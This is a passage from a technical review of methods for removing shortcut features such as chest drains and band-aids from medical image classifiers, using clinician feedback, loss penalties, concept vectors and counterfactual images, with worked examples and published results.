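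For this reason, when a clinician rejects an explanation, developers should test the model before retraining it. For example, if an explanation suggests that a skin lesion model uses the texture of the surrounding skin, developers would first alter that texture to see whether the predictions change. If they don't, the explanation was probably wrong and there is nothing to correct.

If the predictions do change, the next step is to test whether the texture still predicts melanoma when its likely sources are held constant, for example among patients of similar age photographed with the same camera, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. If the association disappears, the clinicians were probably right to reject the texture. If it persists in several hospitals, the texture deserves medical research, and removing it could make the model worse.

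As the chest drain example shows, a persistent association isn't enough to decide whether the model should use a feature. Clinicians also have to ask whether the feature would be present, and mean the same thing, when someone uses the model. They can usually answer this for a drain or an ink mark because they know how it got there. They often can't for an unfamiliar feature, so the feedback needs a separate category for "can't tell".

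Some features will remain undecided because there are too few cases to test them. Developers can leave these features in the model during the first round of retraining and list them for later study. If they remove one, they should keep the original model so that they can compare the two on new patients and reverse the change if the feature turns out to be valid.

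## Retraining an image model with the feedback

Training adjusts a network's parameters to minimize a number called the loss. The usual loss measures only how far the predictions are from the labels, so it doesn't penalize a network for relying on an irrelevant feature such as a chest drain. To change this, developers can add a penalty to the loss, add training images, or alter the network's internal activations. The choice depends mainly on the form of the clinicians' feedback.

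### Marked regions

If clinicians have marked irrelevant regions, developers can penalise the network for being sensitive to them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used this loss, shown here without a standard term that keeps the parameters small:

loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (*A* × *g*)².

The sum runs over every pixel of every training image. *A* is 1 if someone has marked the pixel as irrelevant and 0 if not. *g* is the pixel's input gradient, here the gradient of the sum of the classes' log probabilities. Unmarked pixels add nothing to the penalty, so the network can use them freely. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the prediction error.

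The loss does not reward large gradients in relevant regions, because a confident network's gradients are often small even where it has detected the disease, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Ross and colleagues also chose a penalty over erasing the marked pixels because people's marks can be imprecise. If a radiologist's outline of a drain includes some of the lung edge, the penalty reduces the network's reliance on that edge but leaves it in the image.

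One test of the penalty used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty classified 55% of the test images correctly. Training with the penalty and the squares marked as irrelevant raised accuracy to about 96%, the level the same type of network reached on digits without squares.

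Clinicians need to mark only some of the images. In another test, on images of 25 pixels, marks on about 5% of the training set made the network switch from one rule to another. Marks on 50 images (0.2%) were enough when every training batch included some of the marked images. X-rays are far more complex, so these numbers can't be applied to them, but spreading the marked images across batches takes no extra effort.

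If nobody knows which pixels to mark, developers can train one network, mark the pixels with the largest gradients, and train another network that is penalised for using them. After several rounds, a clinician compares the networks' explanations and chooses among them. One extra round restored normal accuracy on the digits with grey squares, though some later networks began using the squares again. The method depends on the clinician's choice because the penalty would also push a network away from valid evidence.

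### A worked example with two inputs

A simple linear model shows what such a penalty does. Suppose a model predicts disease from a lesion cue and a drain, and all three variables are standardised to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the training data, the lesion cue has a correlation of 0.6 with the disease label and the drain has a correlation of 0.8. Their correlation with each other is 0.4. The model is

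prediction = *a* × lesion cue + *b* × drain.

Least squares chooses the weights with the smallest average squared error, which satisfy two equations:

*a* + 0.4*b* = 0.6
0.4*a* + *b* = 0.8.

Subtracting 0.4 times the first equation from the second leaves 0.84*b* = 0.56, so *b* = 0.67 and *a* = 0.33. The model relies twice as heavily on the drain as on the lesion.

In a linear model, the gradient with respect to the drain is simply *b*. Penalising the squared gradient therefore means adding a multiple of *b*² to the error. With a penalty of 4, the second equation becomes

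0.4*a* + 5*b* = 0.8,

which gives *b* = 0.12 and *a* = 0.55. The lesion's weight rises because the drain had been standing in for part of the information in the lesion cue.

The share of the label's variance that the model explains is

2(0.6*a* + 0.8*b*) − (*a*² + *b*² + 0.8*ab*).

This falls from 0.73 to 0.48. The table compares this with the results for new patients in whom the drain is unrelated to both the disease and the lesion cue. It also shows the effect of penalising the lesion cue by mistake.

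| | Lesion weight | Drain weight | Explained variance, biased data | Explained variance, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.73 | −0.16 |
| Penalty on the drain | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Penalty on the lesion cue | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.67 | −0.54 |

The fall from 0.73 to 0.48 is expected and is not evidence of a worse model, because the drain predicts the label in the biased data. Least squares had already found the best fit to those data, so any other weights must fit them less well. On the new patients, the original model does worse than predicting the average for everyone, which is why its value is negative, while the corrected model explains about a third of the variance.

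A fall in explained variance on the biased data does not prove that the correction was right, either. Penalising the lesion cue reduces it by only 0.06, so a developer who chose the correction with the smallest fall would choose the wrong one.

The same problem affects the choice of λ. Developers normally choose such settings by accuracy on validation data, which are labelled cases kept out of training. If those cases contain the same shortcut, this method will favour little or no penalty. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the penalty and the prediction error are about the same size. In their test, a tenfold difference between the two had little effect on accuracy, but a much larger penalty outweighed the prediction error so heavily that the network's predictions were no better than chance.

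### Penalising a region's whole contribution

A gradient measures the effect of a slight change in each pixel, which may be a poor measure of how much an object such as a band-aid matters as a whole. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, therefore penalised a different explanation, called contextual decomposition. It follows a group of pixels through the network and splits the activations at each layer into the part that came from the group and the part that came from everything else. At the last layer, this gives the group's contribution to the output, β. The loss is

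loss = prediction error + λ × Σ |β − target|,

where the sum runs over the marked groups, after software has rescaled the contributions to lie between 0 and 1. The target for an irrelevant region is zero.

This method, CDEP, also needs fewer computing resources on large networks. To minimise a penalty on gradients, software has to compute the gradient of a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed. CDEP computes the contextual decomposition alongside the ordinary prediction, which takes only a little extra memory. Developers can also freeze the early layers and retrain only the last few, which saves more time.

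Rieger and colleagues applied CDEP to skin images in which coloured patches appeared beside about half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. Software, rather than doctors, marked the patches by dividing each image into segments and selecting those whose colour differed clearly from typical Caucasian skin. This rule could easily fail on darker skin.

CDEP raised the AUROC on images without patches from 0.87 to 0.89, while the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues lowered it to 0.75. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers had to use small batches for the gradient penalty and could not try many settings, due to memory limits. On the digits with grey squares, the gradient penalty did slightly better (99.0% against CDEP's 97.2%).

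Neither penalty works well for a feature with no outline, such as colour. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in the training images and inverted the colours in the test images. They penalised the contributions of single pixels, since one pixel can show a colour but not a shape. This raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the network still relied heavily on colour. The gradient penalty had no effect. As the researchers point out, converting the images to greyscale would have solved the problem. Correcting the images is also the obvious first step when X-rays are inverted or differ in brightness, provided the change doesn't hide signs of disease.

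### Corrected cases

Developers can also use a marked region to make new training images. Teso and Kersting's version of explanatory interactive learning, called CAIPI, does this. Once the program has selected an image and shown its prediction and explanation, the remaining steps are:

1. The clinician corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the reason is wrong, the clinician marks the irrelevant part.
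2. The program makes several copies of the image with the same label and changes the marked part in each one. It can fill the part with random values, with a chosen alternative, or with the same part of another image from the same class.
3. The original and the copies join the training set, developers retrain the model, and the program selects the next image.

CAIPI works with any type of model because it changes only the data. On the clothing images described earlier, it did about as well as the gradient penalty.

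Copies with the chest drain removed solve only half of the problem. Suppose a training set has 100 collapsed lungs, 80 of them with a drain, and 100 other lungs, 2 of them with a drain.

| Training set | Collapsed lungs with a drain | Other lungs with a drain | Share of drained lungs that are collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 98% |
| With 80 drain-free copies of collapsed lungs | 80 of 180 | 2 of 100 | 98% |
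| With 78 more copies, of other lungs with a drain added | 80 of 180 | 80 of 178 | 50% |

The drain-free copies teach the model that a lung without a drain can still be collapsed. But however many of these copies developers add, nearly every lung with a drain in the training images is collapsed, so the model can go on treating a drain as proof of a collapse. Developers therefore also have to add drains to images of lungs that aren't collapsed.

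If developers edit only the images that show a collapsed lung, the model can learn to treat traces of the editing as a sign of the condition. They can prevent this by editing images with and without a collapsed lung in the same way, including some harmless edits that neither add nor remove a drain.

The main difficulty is making good edits. A drain that crosses the lung edge, for example, is much harder to remove convincingly than a letter in the corner. Ross and colleagues say one advantage of their penalty is that nobody has to work out how to alter each kind of feature, and Rieger and colleagues note that a suitable set of altered images is often too difficult or expensive to make.

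### Yes-or-no artifact labels

If clinicians have recorded only whether each image contains the artifact, developers can fit a concept vector to those labels and correct the model along that direction. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach as Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). It now has several versions, which add the direction, remove it or penalise the network for using it.

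Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the images used to fit the vector should all come from one class. If most images with a drain show a collapsed lung and most images without a drain do not, the vector will represent both the drain and the disease.

**Removing the direction.** Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) inserts a step after a chosen layer. If *a* is the list of activations at that layer and *v* is the concept vector, scaled to length 1, the step replaces *a* with

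*a* − (*v* · *a*)*v* + (*v* · *z*)*v*,

where *z* is the average activation of images without the artifact. Suppose an X-ray with a drain scores 5 along the drain direction and a typical X-ray without one scores 1. The step changes the 5 to 1 and leaves the rest of the activations alone. If the artifact appeared in only one class during training, this may be enough without any retraining.

**Adding the direction.** Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) instead sets *z* in the formula to the average for images with the artifact, so every X-ray scores about 5. The original model would classify most of them as showing a collapsed lung, so developers have to retrain the later layers. During retraining, the drain signal no longer helps to predict the label because it is the same in every image. In one experiment, Anders and colleagues added the direction at half strength and only half of the time.

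With either version, developers must freeze the layers before the inserted step. Otherwise the network could learn to represent the drain in a different direction, which the step would miss.

**Penalising the direction.** Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues developed later, adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × (*G* · *v*)².

*G* is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, so *G* · *v* measures how much the output would change if the drain signal became slightly stronger. The penalty is the same as that of Ross and colleagues, except that it uses a concept vector instead of a mask. Developers can apply it to selected classes, which they cannot do with P-ClArC. This is useful when a feature is irrelevant to one diagnosis but valid for another.

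Concept vectors can represent artifacts that nobody could outline, such as brightness or a colour cast. However, these methods assume that the artifact has its own direction in the activations, separate from that of the disease. If the two directions overlap, P-ClArC removes some of the evidence of disease from every patient's image, including images without a drain. To reduce this harm, Bareeva and colleagues have since proposed a version that suppresses the direction only under certain conditions.

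The best layer for the correction also varies. Anders and colleagues found that correcting a simple repeated pattern worked best at the input. Delzer and Bender found different best layers for two versions of the same image collection, and concluded that developers have to try many layers.

### Judged counterfactual images

In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Bender and colleagues introduced in 2023, the clinician judges altered images and never has to name or mark the artifact. For the collapsed lung, it works as follows:

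1. Developers train a generative model on the same X-rays as the classifier.
2. For each X-ray, the generative model makes a small, realistic change that reverses the classifier's prediction. It might erase the drain, after which the classifier no longer reports a collapse.
3. A radiologist looks at the altered X-ray and decides whether the lung is still collapsed.
4. If it is, the change was irrelevant to the diagnosis. The altered X-ray joins the training set with its original label, "collapsed".
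5. If the change really did remove the collapse, developers discard the image, because the training set usually has plenty of similar cases.
6. Developers retrain the classifier and, if necessary, repeat the process.

This produces the cases that are missing from the training data, such as collapsed lungs without a drain, and can work even if the original data contain none. CAIPI also makes altered copies, but the clinician has to identify what to alter, whereas in CFKD the classifier's weaknesses determine the changes.

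Developers can track progress by feedback accuracy, the share of altered images in which the clinician agrees that the diagnosis has changed. If a radiologist agrees with 300 of 1,000 changes in the first round and 900 of 1,000 in the next, the features the classifier uses to identify a collapsed lung have become much closer to those the radiologist uses.

Judging the altered images could take one radiologist 40 hours per round. Delzer and Bender generated four altered images for each original, or 4,000 for a set of 1,000, and Kayser and colleagues measured 36 seconds per X-ray. Judging only a sample would take less time, but Delzer and Bender's study doesn't show how small the sample could be, because a second model did all the judging.

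### How the methods compare

Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD with two methods that don't use explanations:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group of cases.
- Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest error.

A group here is a combination of label and confounder, such as "collapsed lung without a drain". Each test had four groups, two of which are usually rare in biased data. The researchers used two sets of medical images, breast-cancer slides in which a colour difference between two hospitals predicted the label, and images of ovarian follicles in which a follicle's size predicted its maturity. They also used artificial squares and photographs of faces. Most of the datasets came in two versions, one with both classes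 biased and one with only one class biased, for a total of nine tests.

Every test except the one on follicles had only 800 training images, with 8 in each rare group. The table gives the average accuracy across the four groups, with the worst group's accuracy in brackets, both in percent. The first row is a simple mean of the study's nine results.

| | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
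|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all nine tests | 64.7 (22.3) | 68.8 (35.8) | 71.3 (48.4) | 75.2 (47.9) | 78.9 (60.5) | 84.1 (63.4) |
| Cancer slides, both classes biased | 55.3 (9.2) | 63.2 (23.0) | 72.6 (53.9) | 72.1 (62.6) | 81.3 (68.7) | 78.7 (45.9) |
| Cancer slides, one class biased | 75.4 (42.1) | 81.8 (60.5) | 81.0 (75.6) | 81.5 (65.3) | 75.1 (54.9) | 75.4 (36.2) |
| Follicles | 72.5 (48.1) | 82.7 (70.8) | 79.2 (66.7) | 76.6 (66.7) | 79.8 (66.7) | 83.9 (66.7) |

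The explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and CFKD was the most consistent. It had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine tests and the second highest in two more.

The medical results are less clear. CFKD had the best average on the follicles but gave no improvement on the slides with one biased class. DFR did best on those slides, and CFKD's accuracy in its worst group fell. Across the three medical tests, CFKD's mean accuracy in the worst group was 49.6%, the lowest of the five methods, compared with 65.4% for Group DRO. The worst group may matter more than the average to a hospital worried about missing collapsed lungs in patients without drains.

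Delzer and Bender could not explain the failure on the slides, though a pathologist might have found the fault. The altered images looked plausible to them, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether the tissue had really changed.

Bender co-developed CFKD and the image generator it uses here, and both researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper on the method, so the study is not an independent test of the winning method. The model that stood in for the expert had also learned from balanced data, which none of the other methods could use. Its feedback may have been better or worse than a busy clinician's.

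The other two methods may have been at a disadvantage. The inventors of DFR recommend retraining the last layer on images the network has not seen before. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender reused training images, most of which the networks already classified perfectly, so there was little left to learn from them. DFR did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of 8.

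### Missing labels and small validation sets

All of these methods except CFKD require labels showing which images contain the artifact. Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, the heatmap-sorting method described earlier, and got usable labels for only five of the nine. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they usually had to outline the groups by hand. In one set of face images, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to a rare group belonged there. In one version of the cancer slides, it grouped some images by a black bar across them and missed the colour difference.

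Wrong labels can make a correction harmful. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's average accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which was lower than with no correction. It would be worth a clinician's time to check the labels, as in the concept-vector search described earlier.

Small validation sets caused as much trouble as missing labels. Each rare group except the follicles had only two validation images. One more correct answer in such a group raises the average group accuracy by 12.5 points, so a bad model can get the best score by luck. This is especially risky for RR-ClArC, which has many settings and was very sensitive to small changes in them.

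Even with the larger follicle set, validation results led the researchers to choose a P-ClArC model that scored 76.6% on the test images, when the same model with a pattern-based concept vector would have scored 81.1%. Developers who have few examples of rare cases may do better to try fewer settings and to save some of those examples for validation instead of using nearly all of them for training.

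### Separating the confounder inside the network

When every training image already has a reliable label for the confounder, developers may not need explanations to correct the model. Müller and Berens tested several such methods, including ones that split the network's internal features into a part for the disease and a part for the confounder. The loss is

loss = error on both predictions + λ × dependence between the two parts.

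Distance correlation measures dependence and is zero only if the two parts are statistically independent. Mutual information is another measure, which a second network has to estimate. Adversarial training instead uses a single set of features and penalises the network if a classifier can predict the confounder from them.

The table shows the AUROC for detecting pleural effusion in chest X-rays. In 95% of the training images, the patient's sex and diagnosis were paired in the same way. The reversed test set had the opposite pairing.

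| Method | Original test set | Reversed test set | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.79 | 0.46 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52 |

Rebalancing the data by repeating the rarer combinations of sex and diagnosis achieved almost all of the improvement by itself, but it removed less information about sex than rebalancing and distance correlation did together. A simple classifier could still predict sex from the disease part of the network with 67% accuracy after rebalancing alone, compared with 54% when the researchers also used distance correlation, 85% with no correction, and 50% by guessing.

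The combination was more useful on eye scans with artificial noise as the confounder. On the reversed test set, the AUROC was 0.74 with no correction, 0.90 with rebalancing and 0.98 with both methods. The advantage over the uncorrected model appeared only when the association in the training data was strong (about 90% or more).

Müller and Berens did not test any explanation-based method, so their results can't be ranked against those of Delzer and Bender. Simple balancing may have performed better here because there were more rare cases, since the chest X-ray collection had about 100,000 training images. It seems sensible to try rebalancing first if the confounder is known and labelled, and each rare group has at least a few hundred cases. That figure is a rough judgment, not a finding from either study.

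### How much of the network to retrain

Retraining only the last layer is fast and needs few images. It works only if the network has already learned to detect the disease but gives the artifact too much weight. If the network never learned to recognise the edge of a collapsed lung, reweighting its features won't help, and developers have to retrain earlier layers too.

Delzer and Bender suggest that this limit may explain why DFR barely improved the model on the artificial squares, from 51.1% to 52.1%, when both classes were biased. But CFKD also retrained only the last layer and reached 94.5% with the same network. The network must already have contained the useful features, so the obstacle was probably the shortage of suitable images.

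Retraining the whole network can change the features themselves, but it takes longer and makes the network more likely to memorise the few rare cases. Group DRO often needed several hundred passes through the training data, and sometimes more than a thousand, along with an unusually strong penalty on large parameters to limit memorisation. P-ClArC never needed more than 25 passes and usually finished in a minute or two. RR-ClArC sometimes needed more than 200. CFKD required the most computation because it had to generate images.

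### Artifacts that overlap the disease

All of these methods have the most difficulty when the drain overlaps the edge of the collapsed lung. A mask over the drain can also cover the edge, and a narrower mask leaves part of the drain available to the network. A concept vector fitted to such images may also include the edge. Editing a copy of the image may erase the collapse but leave the label "collapsed", which would train the model on a wrong label.

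A stronger penalty cannot teach the network to tell a collapsed lung from a chest drain, because it pushes the network away from both features. It has to be trained on examples in which one is present without the other. The safest examples are real X-rays of patients before the drain went in, and of patients whose lung has re-expanded but who still have the drain. A radiologist may improve the model more by finding a few dozen of each than by spending the same time outlining drains.

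## Checking that the correction worked

Retraining can change a model's explanations without much changing its predictions, or the reverse. Developers should therefore check both the model's behaviour and its explanations on data that was not used to make the correction.

Validation images, like training images, are unsuitable for this test. Developers use validation images to choose settings such as the weight of a penalty, so a good score on those images is partly a result of that choice. The labels and outlines that mark the artifact in the test should also be independent of those used for the correction. Suppose software outlines the chest drains for retraining but misses thin ones. If the same software selects the drains for the test, it will miss thin drains again, and nobody will notice that the model still relies on them.

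The mix of cases in the validation and test sets also matters. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) linked artificial marks to the diagnosis in the training images but spread them evenly across both classes in the validation and test images. A model could not raise its validation score by relying on the marks, so choosing the model with the best score did not favour the shortcut. With a real artifact, a team has to find enough of the rare cases, such as collapsed lungs without a drain, to put some in each set.

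### What to measure

No single measure is enough, because each can miss a fault that another would catch.

| Measure | What it is | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact relevance | The share of a heatmap's total score that falls on the artifact | Any reliance that the heatmap does not reflect |
| Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Reliance on the artifact, which can raise this score |
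| Artifact-inserted accuracy | Accuracy after developers add the artifact to test images of every class | Reliance on a different feature |
| Worst-subgroup accuracy | Accuracy in the weakest combination of disease and artifact | Small changes, if the subgroup has few cases |
| Accuracy at outside hospitals | Accuracy on patients from places that supplied no training data | Shortcuts that work everywhere, such as the drain |

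A model that does not rely on the artifact should be about as accurate on the test set with the artifact inserted as on the ordinary one. The artifact needs to be inserted into every class, because if only the melanomas had rulers, a model that used rulers to identify melanoma would still score well.

A model can have high overall accuracy and still perform badly on a small subgroup. Suppose a test set has 90 collapsed lungs with a drain, 10 collapsed lungs without one, and 900 lungs that have not collapsed. A model that classifies 86, 3 and 873 of these correctly, respectively, is 96.2% accurate but misses seven of the ten collapsed lungs without a drain. With only ten such cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 30% detection rate is about 7% to 65%, so the team could not tell whether a modest improvement after retraining was real.

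Developers should also check the model's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match the actual rates of disease. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 30% probability of disease, about 30% have it. AUROC measured among patients with drains can't show that all their probabilities are too high, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a pneumothorax model that was over-confident for patients with a drain and under-confident for those without. A team can compare predicted and actual rates in each group before and after the correction. The test patients should resemble those the model will serve, because calibration depends on how common the disease is.

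### Three rounds of correction on skin images

In 2023 Pahde and colleagues tested several corrections on networks that sort skin lesions into eight classes. They kept a tenth of their 25,331 images for testing. One artifact was the band-aid, which the networks used as evidence of a harmless mole. The researchers retrained only the last layers, for ten passes through the data. To make a test set with inserted artifacts, they cut band-aids out of real photographs and pasted them onto other test images.

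They reported accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive calls that are right) with sensitivity (the share of true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity).

A model with a precision of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 0.60 has an F1 of 0.69, or 69 on the percentage scale used below. When there are several classes, researchers usually average F1 over them. Averaging makes F1 more informative than accuracy if one class is much more common than the others, as harmless moles are in this collection.

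In a VGG-16 network, penalising gradients on the band-aids cut artifact relevance from 45.5% to 14.3%. F1 rose from 59.7 to 64.2 on the images with inserted band-aids but fell from 73.9 to 71.8 on the ordinary test images. The gap between the two test sets shrank from 14.2 points to 7.6, though 2.1 points of the reduction came from the lower score on ordinary images.

Both changes are hard to interpret precisely. The ordinary test images include moles photographed with band-aids, so the network's score may have dropped partly because it stopped using the shortcut. The remaining gap may come entirely from pasted band-aids covering part of the lesion, rather than from reliance on them. Pasting same-sized patches of plain skin instead would show how much of the gap comes from covering the lesion.

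The test was also not fully independent of the correction. The researchers used the same software, which outlined band-aids with a concept vector, to make the masks for retraining, cut out band-aids for the test set and measure artifact relevance. Any part of a band-aid that the vector missed would be missing from all three.

Pahde and colleagues then used the same penalty to correct a VGG-16 network in three rounds, first for ink from skin markers, then for band-aids, then for rulers. They kept the earlier penalties in each new round so that the network would not start relying on the earlier artifacts again. Each cell below gives artifact relevance in percent, followed by F1 on images with that artifact inserted.

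| Artifacts corrected so far | Skin marker | Band-aid | Ruler | Ordinary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 / 61.3 | 45.5 / 59.7 | 24.2 / 60.5 | 73.9 |
| Skin marker | 13.1 / 61.6 | 35.0 / 61.0 | 21.3 / 60.7 | 73.8 |
| Skin marker and band-aid | 12.8 / 61.5 | 16.8 / 63.6 | 16.8 / 61.1 | 73.9 |
| All three | 14.6 / 62.0 | 15.7 / 63.4 | 8.5 / 64.0 | 74.0 |

F1 for band-aids and for rulers rose most in the round that targeted each. The skin-marker penalty also reduced relevance on band-aids by more than ten points, probably because the network used some of the same internal features for both. Ordinary F1 hardly changed over the three rounds, so removing band-aids need not lower it by 2.1 points, as the single correction did.

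The improvements are modest, however. After all three rounds, F1 on the artifact-inserted images was still 10 to 12 points below the ordinary score. F1 had risen by only 0.7 points for skin markers, a difference too small to interpret without confidence intervals, which the study does not report.

### When heatmaps and behaviour disagree

In a more controlled test, the researchers added the words "Clever Hans" to 10% of the melanoma training images, varying the text's size, position and angle. They did the same with half of the hand X-rays from the youngest children in a bone-age collection. They could then add the text to every test image without cutting anything out. The table shows four of the results before and after correction.

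| Images and network | Correction | Artifact relevance (%) | F1 with text inserted | Ordinary F1 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, EfficientNet | A-ClArC | 63.9 → 65.6 | 38.8 → 72.4 | 81.4 |
| Skin, EfficientNet | Gradient penalty | 63.9 → 24.6 | 38.8 → 65.8 | 83.3 |
| Skin, VGG-16 | Gradient penalty | 76.3 → 12.0 | 7.7 → 39.2 | 77.7 |
| Hands, VGG-16 | CDEP | 57.5 → 21.4 | 16.2 → 26.9 | 82.7 |

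A-ClArC, which adds the artifact's direction to every image during retraining, made the EfficientNet network far less sensitive to the text, but about two thirds of the score in its heatmaps still fell on the text. Pahde and colleagues suggest that this is because A-ClArC encourages the network to develop other ways of reaching a prediction but does not directly penalise the use of the artifact.

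A heatmap can still highlight an artifact that doesn't affect the prediction, because the heatmap divides up the score for one class, while the prediction depends on how the classes compare. Suppose text in the image adds 4 points to the score for every class. A lesion that scored 2 for melanoma and 3 for a harmless mole would then score 6 and 7. The prediction and its probability don't change, but 4 of the mole's 7 points come from the text, so a heatmap could assign 57% of the mole score to the text. The study does not establish whether this happened in the EfficientNet network.

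For EfficientNet, accuracy on images with the text was 79.4% after A-ClArC and 65.9% after the gradient penalty. The gradient penalty left lower artifact relevance, so a team that compared only relevance would choose the correction that was less accurate on these images. High artifact relevance after a correction is a reason to test the model with the artifact inserted and removed, and teams should use those results to judge whether the correction worked.

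The opposite mismatch, where the heatmap improves but the model still relies on the irrelevant feature, is more dangerous. After the gradient penalty, inserting text still cut the VGG-16 skin network's accuracy from 85.4% to 32.4%, even though only 12% of the heatmap score fell on the text. A reviewer could easily take that low score as success. The same problem occurred on the hand X-rays with CDEP, which penalises a region's contribution. Relevance fell by almost two thirds, but accuracy was 23.4% with the text inserted, compared with 80.8% on ordinary images.

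One possible reason is that a small share of the score can still decide a prediction. Another is that a gradient measures only the effect of a slight change. For example, a network's melanoma score might rise steeply as the text becomes visible and then level off. Making fully visible text slightly lighter or darker would then barely change the score, so the gradient would be close to zero even though removing the text would reverse the prediction.

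It helps to check a correction with a different type of explanation from the one penalised in training, since a network can satisfy the penalty and still use the shortcut. Even this check can overstate the correction. Pahde and colleagues penalised gradients but measured artifact relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, and in the VGG-16 skin network the measured relevance still fell far more than the network's reliance on the artifact.

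### Later results on four types of medical data

In 2025 Pahde and colleagues tested corrections on skin photographs, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and heart tracings (ECGs), after adding an artificial artifact to each type of data. The table gives the results for skin images, where they added a black circle, like the one seen through a microscope, to 20% of the melanomas.

| Network | Correction | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with circle inserted | Artifact relevance |
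|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | None | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| VGG16 | Gradient penalty | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| VGG16 | RR-ClArC | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| VGG16 | P-ClArC | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| ResNet50 | None | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| ResNet50 | Gradient penalty | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| ResNet50 | RR-ClArC | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | P-ClArC | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Vision transformer | None | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
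| Vision transformer | Gradient penalty | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Vision transformer | RR-ClArC | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Vision transformer | P-ClArC | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The best correction depended on the network. RR-ClArC, which penalises sensitivity along a concept vector, raised ResNet50's accuracy from 0.62 to 0.96 on endoscopy images with an inserted timestamp, and from 0.44 to 0.79 on brightened chest X-rays. Both results nearly matched the network's ordinary accuracy. RR-ClArC barely helped the vision transformer.

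These figures also show why a team can't set one acceptable level of artifact relevance for all models. The uncorrected transformer had a relevance of 0.16, yet the circle cut its accuracy to 0.27. ResNet50 had a higher relevance after RR-ClArC, 0.42, but its accuracy was 0.76. This difference may be partly due to the transformer's heatmaps, since Pahde and colleagues note a lack of reliable methods for computing them.

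The study also measured concept sensitivity, the quantity that RR-ClArC penalises. After RR-ClArC, the transformer's sensitivity to the circle fell from 1.47 to 0.00, but its accuracy with the circle inserted rose only from 0.27 to 0.31. Its sensitivity to the endoscopy timestamp also fell to zero, while accuracy stayed at 0.42. These results confirm that training met its target, but they are weak evidence that the model stopped using the shortcut. The artifact may still have affected the prediction through other directions in the network, or through changes too large for a gradient to measure.

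The researchers also compared exact masks, hand-drawn or otherwise, with outlines that software computed from a concept vector. For the gradient penalty on VGG16, the automatic outlines did almost as well, with accuracies of 0.70 to 0.73 on the circle images, compared with 0.73 for exact masks. On ResNet50 they reached only 0.43 to 0.44, compared with 0.51, so how well automatic outlines can replace drawing depends on the network.

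The ECG results show how the choice of accuracy measure can hide a fault. The researchers planted the burst of static linked to a thickened left ventricle, one of 23 conditions. The false-alarm rate below is the share of tracings without a thickened ventricle that the network labels as having one after the researchers insert the static.

| Correction | Accuracy with static inserted | False-alarm rate | Artifact relevance |
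|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| P-ClArC | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The static caused a false diagnosis in 43% of the patients who did not have the condition, yet the uncorrected accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.96 on clean tracings. If accuracy is an average over 23 yes-or-no decisions, a 43% error rate on one of them lowers the average by only about two points, which matches the difference. A team should therefore report the error rate for the affected diagnosis separately.

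Artifact relevance rose after the gradient penalty, even though there were fewer false alarms. A related measure, based on how often the static direction pushed the prediction up rather than down, got slightly worse after P-ClArC, even though P-ClArC had almost eliminated the false alarms. In this test, anyone who relied on these two measures could have rejected a successful correction.

All of these corrections targeted artifacts that the researchers had planted, so they had exact labels and could insert the same mark cleanly. Real band-aids and pacemakers vary more, so the smaller gains on real skin artifacts in 2023 are probably a better guide to what a hospital should expect.

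### A correction that began with a clinician's warning

A correction can also begin without any explanation of the model. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), clinicians requested models in plain language from a coding agent, a language-model program that writes and runs code. A clinician who wanted a pneumothorax detector drew on clinical knowledge, not a heatmap, to warn that chest drains could become a shortcut.

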